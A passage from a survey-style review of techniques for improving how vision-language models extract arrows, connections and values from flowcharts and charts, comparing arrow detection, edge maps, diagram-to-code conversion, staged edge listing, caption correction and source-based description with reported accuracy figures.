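5. It writes a prompt that lists, for every box, the text inside it, the steps before it and the steps after it. GPT-4o receives this prompt with the image and a question.

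Human graders marked 72 of GPT-4o's 90 answers correct when it worked from the image alone and 80 with the pipeline, a rise from 80% to 89%. When GPT-4o graded the same answers, the gain was three answers instead of eight. The questions cover only 30 flowcharts.

With the pipeline, GPT-4o answered all 30 questions about the next step correctly, up from 25, and 45 of 50 questions about branches, up from 41. On ten questions about an earlier step, its score fell from six to five. Those questions asked for a second step leading into a box, and the program had trouble with boxes that several arrows enter. It also linked some arrow ends to the wrong box, which gave GPT-4o false connections as fact.

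*FlowExtract* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) traces the arrows on troubleshooting flowcharts from a consumer electronics factory without using a vision-language model. The program detects each arrowhead, whose pointed end shows which box the arrow leads to. From the blunt end, it follows the line segments back to the box where the arrow starts.

The detector was trained on 25 flowcharts and tested on seven, which contain 93 arrowheads. The program's Node F1 was 98.8% and its Edge F1 was 66.7%. Of the connections it reported, 85.5% were right, but it found only 54.6% of the real ones, mainly because the detector missed arrowheads that were small or partly covered. Two vision-language models had Edge F1 scores of 10.7% and 1.5% on the same set of documents. Both models are small and old, so this comparison doesn't show how the program would perform against GPT-5.6.

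Gil de Avalle and colleagues prefer a program that misses connections to one that invents them, because human checkers notice a gap more easily than a plausible false statement. This preference makes sense only if the checker has the flowchart open. The program also gave the right label ("yes", "no" or none) to only 73.8% of the connections it detected, so a technician could still take the wrong branch.

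### Adding an outline of the figure

Dou and colleagues keep the vision-language model but give it a second image, an edge map, which shows the flowchart's outlines as bare lines without colours or fills. Canny edge detection, a standard algorithm, makes this map by marking every place where the brightness changes sharply. The model then converts the two images into Mermaid, the simple code that lists each arrow.

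The researchers tested this method, called EdgeFlow, on 52 flowcharts from Huawei's requirements documents and 40 clean synthetic ones. The table shows F1 scores in percent.

| | Nodes: image only | Nodes: with edge map | Edges: image only | Edges: with edge map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial, Qwen3-VL-32B | 63.8 | 81.2 | 48.9 | 65.9 |
| Industrial, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 58.2 | 66.0 | 36.3 | 46.3 |
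| Synthetic, Qwen3-VL-32B | 91.7 | 93.0 | 88.9 | 90.4 |
| Synthetic, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 93.3 | 93.5 | 91.2 | 91.1 |

The edge map helped much more on the industrial flowcharts, which are noisier, partly from scanning and photocopying. Dou and colleagues credit it with making thin lines stand out, but it also outlines letters, and better labels rather than better line tracing could explain the whole gain in edges. An edge counts as right only if the labels at both ends match exactly. If 63.8% of labels are right, both ends of an arrow should be right about 41% of the time, and at 81.2% this rises to 66%.

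They also chose the algorithm's settings on the same 52 flowcharts. For Qwen3-VL-32B, every setting they tried beat the plain image. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, only the best of six did. The other five gave an Edge F1 between 20% and 34%, below the 36.3% the model reached without an edge map, so an untested setting can easily make the output worse.

Huawei's engineers want complete paths because each path becomes a test case. One wrong label or missing arrow makes a path wrong. Even with the edge map, Qwen3-VL-32B's F1 for complete paths was only 29%.

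### Turning the diagram into code

Another approach is to have a model rewrite the diagram as code and then work from the code alone. In *Beyond End-to-End VLMs*, Ye, Dash and colleagues (2024) tested their version, TextFlow, on 2,005 questions about 200 flowcharts from Singh and colleagues' collection. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the code was in Graphviz, a language similar to Mermaid.

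| Model reading the flowchart | Answers from the image | Answers from its own code | GPT-4o answers from that code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.6 | 82.7 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 65.7 | 80.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 64.1 | 64.6 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 53.4 | 48.4 | 59.6 |

When flowcharts were converted to code, GPT-4o gained 20 points on questions about the structure of the whole flowchart and 14 on facts stated in boxes, but only 3 on questions that required following the flow. Qwen2-VL-7B did worse with code because it converted the flowcharts badly. In a sample of 50, its Edge F1 was 28%.

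When a model converts a diagram into code, the code contains whatever the model misread. Ye and colleagues examined 50 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers and found that most began in the conversion, often at decisions with several arrows or where the model had reworded a label. They also gave GPT-4o graph software that could count and search the connections. It then answered 99.8% of the questions about structure correctly when it had the correct code, but 83.2% when it used code it had written itself.

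The flowcharts in this test are easy to convert. GPT-4o's Edge F1 was 93% on the sample of 50, compared with 47% on the workflows in Knossos. TextFlow would probably help much less with a crowded food web.

A person can also check code one connection at a time, and this second advantage matters more for descriptions. A model might produce the following code for the laboratory flowchart described earlier.

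```
A[Collect sample] --> B[Filter]
B --> C[Measure]
C --> D{Stable?}
D -- yes --> E[Report]
D -- no --> A
```

A checker compares each line with its arrow in the figure, including both ends, the direction and any label. The checker also has to look for arrows that match no line. The last line is wrong because the "no" arrow leads back to "Filter", not to "Collect sample". Changing the final A to B corrects it, and a description generated from the corrected code will also be right. In prose, the same error could go unnoticed in a sentence such as "Unstable samples go through the procedure again".

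*Flowchart2Mermaid* (Deka and Devereux, 2025) presents a web application for this kind of correction. The application converts an uploaded flowchart into Mermaid code and redraws the diagram from it. Users can click on a label to change it, drag in new shapes, or type an instruction such as "connect start to review". Editing either the code or the drawing updates the other.

On 200 flowcharts from the same collection, the Edge F1 of five models ranged from 74% for GPT-4o-mini to 98% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1, one of the models tested, also did the grading. Nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's code ran without errors, so code that runs may still draw the wrong connections. Deka and Devereux say that users need to review the output, but they didn't measure how many errors people catch with the tool. A blind person can read the code line by line with a screen reader but still needs someone else to compare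 it with the figure.

### Listing a few connections at a time

The shorter answers that Guo and colleagues tested are part of a method called Ariadne. Each answer covers the arrows that leave about three nodes. Each request includes the diagram and the complete list of nodes, so an answer can include arrows to any node. A program then merges the answers. Every arrow starts at exactly one node, so splitting the task this way doesn't leave any out.

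Ariadne raised Qwen3-VL-8B's Edge F1 on Knossos by 45.5 points. Training on 18,000 diagrams accounted for 33.9 of those points, and dividing the task into stages accounted for the other 11.6.

Guo and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why shorter lists could help. Suppose the chance of an error rises by a fixed amount α with each further edge in a list. If a diagram has m edges, and the groups contain m₁, m₂, …, mₖ of them, staging reduces the expected number of errors by

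(α ÷ 2) × (m² − m₁² − m₂² − … − mₖ²)

For 23 edges in groups of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 3, this comes to 210α. If α is half a percentage point, staging prevents about one error per diagram.

The assumption evidently doesn't hold for every model, since staging lowered GPT-5.6's score by four points. It also raised the cost per diagram from about 5 cents to 15 and the average time from 23 seconds to 37. Guo and colleagues suggest that the strongest models can already handle nodes and edges together. That would explain why staging didn't help GPT-5.6, but not why its score fell.

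The gains were smaller on real diagrams. The table gives Edge F1 in percent on the 162 that Guo and colleagues used.

| Model | Web-style | Network-style |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.1 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with Ariadne | 68.6 | 53.2 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 55.2 | 45.1 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash with Ariadne | 73.4 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5.6, one step | 80.3 | 68.7 |

Ariadne's version of Qwen3-VL-8B beat GPT-5.6 by more than ten points on Knossos but lost to it on both kinds of real diagram. One reason is that training on synthetic diagrams made the model worse at reading real labels, lowering its Node F1 on the real diagrams from 92.2% to 85.8%. Combining the untrained model's nodes with the trained model's edges raised average Edge F1 from 60.9% to 67.3%. Anyone who trains a model this way should therefore test whether to train it on nodes.

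### Correcting a finished description

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tried to correct errors in model-written chart captions. In their method, a small, specially trained model converts the chart into a table. GPT-4 then compares the caption with the table, explains each error it finds and writes a corrected caption. A person can read the explanations and reject a bad correction.

The share of captions from the three small chart models that Bard judged accurate rose from 43% to 81%. Bard's ratings were lenient, since people had found only about one in five of those models' captions free of errors. An automatic faithfulness score for captions by GPT-4V and Bard rose only from 31.1 to 34.3 out of 100, and that score agreed weakly with human ratings.

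Huang and colleagues also had people check corrected captions for 90 charts. These captions had about half the error rate of those that GPT-4V corrected directly from the chart. GPT-4V did particularly badly on captions that it and Bard had written. In one example, a caption put concern about crime at 44%, but the chart showed 21%. GPT-4V kept the wrong number and only changed the order of the items. GPT-4V was better at removing information that did not come from the chart.

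Later systems also check and revise their descriptions. *ChartInsighter* (2025) summarises charts of values over time by analysing them in sections, so it can mistake the highest point in one section for the highest overall. To catch such errors, a language model analyses doubtful sentences again and revises them if the second result differs.

Correction improves a description only slightly when the first draft is already good. *ChartLens* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) won a competition that required a data table and a summary for each of 3,807 charts. A small model, Granite-Vision-4.1-4B, produced the first drafts. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared each table with the chart and edited it, and GPT-5.5 revised summaries that left out too much of the text printed on the chart.

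Correction alone raised the overall score from 68.3 to 68.4 out of 100. The accuracy of numbers in the tables rose by 1.5 points, but in the summaries it fell by about one point. Giving GPT-5.5 the text that recognition software had extracted from the chart reversed that loss and raised the overall score to 69.1. This score averages four measures, including word overlap, so it is only a rough guide to faithfulness.

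One successful correction removed ten months of invented data from a table that ran to December 2019, although the chart stopped in February. In a failed case, the system read several numbers correctly but swapped the columns "Increased a little" and "Increased a lot", and the summary repeated part of the mistake. An account of the survey based on that summary could be badly wrong even if every number in it had been read correctly.

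Redrawing the chart from its caption, as in *ChartCap*, can filter out bad captions but doesn't repair them. It can also reject an accurate caption if the code that redraws the chart fails.

### Describing from the source

A program that has the plotting code or data can describe a chart without reading its pixels. *MatplotAlt* takes the labels, axis ranges and values from the chart object that Matplotlib keeps in memory and inserts them into fixed sentences. For 100 VisText charts, 57 of its descriptions had no factual errors, compared with 19 of GPT-4 Turbo's. None of MatplotAlt's descriptions had a wrong value or label.

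The remaining errors came from interpretation. Matplotlib stores a chart's lines and shapes but not its type, so the program has to infer the type, and it didn't recognise area charts. It named the wrong type in 30 descriptions and gave the wrong trend in 16. On the more varied charts from Matplotlib's gallery, 65 of 100 descriptions had no factual error, but 67 left out context readers would need.

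GPT-4 Turbo can fill some of these gaps if it receives the fixed sentences with the image. The number of error-free descriptions then rose from 10 to 45 on the VisText charts and from 33 to 39 on the gallery charts. But the model also copied mistakes that it could have corrected by looking at the image, including most of the wrong chart types in the sentences. Adding data tables also helped.

This approach suits computational notebooks, which combine code, text and the charts the code produces. *MatplotAlt* cites an analysis of 100,000 notebooks in which 99.8% of the images produced by code had no alt text, even though the source was there. But most published figures come without their source. Papers usually print only the picture of a Mermaid or Graphviz flowchart, not the code that lists every connection.

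### What each remedy requires

The table compares the methods as the researchers tested them. The last column gives the main thing a person still has to check.

| Remedy | Training | Source file | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting arrows | A detector, on a few dozen labelled flowcharts | No | Missed arrows and branch labels |
| Adding an edge map | None, but the settings need tuning for each model | No | Every connection |
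| Converting to code | None | No | Every connection, one line at a time |
| Listing edges in stages | 18,000 diagrams for most of the gain | No | Labels and connections on real diagrams |
| Correcting a chart description | A model that converts charts to tables | No | Values attached to the wrong category |
| Describing from the source | None for fixed sentences | Yes | Chart type, trends and missing context |

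The source file is the best choice when it exists, because it prevents most misread values and connections. Without it, converting an important diagram to code is the most practical option, provided that someone who can see the diagram checks the code. Checking a typical Knossos diagram would take about 20 comparisons, which is reasonable for a textbook or a safety procedure but not for every figure in thousands of papers.

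Arrow detection and edge maps may no longer be worth using with the strongest models. Researchers tested them with GPT-4o and mid-sized Qwen models, and Dou and colleagues' edge map did harm only on a few flowcharts that the model had already read well. GPT-5.6 still makes many mistakes on food webs and circuits, where lines cross, so it would make sense to test these methods on those diagrams next. Authors could make much of this unnecessary by publishing the data table or diagram code with each figure.
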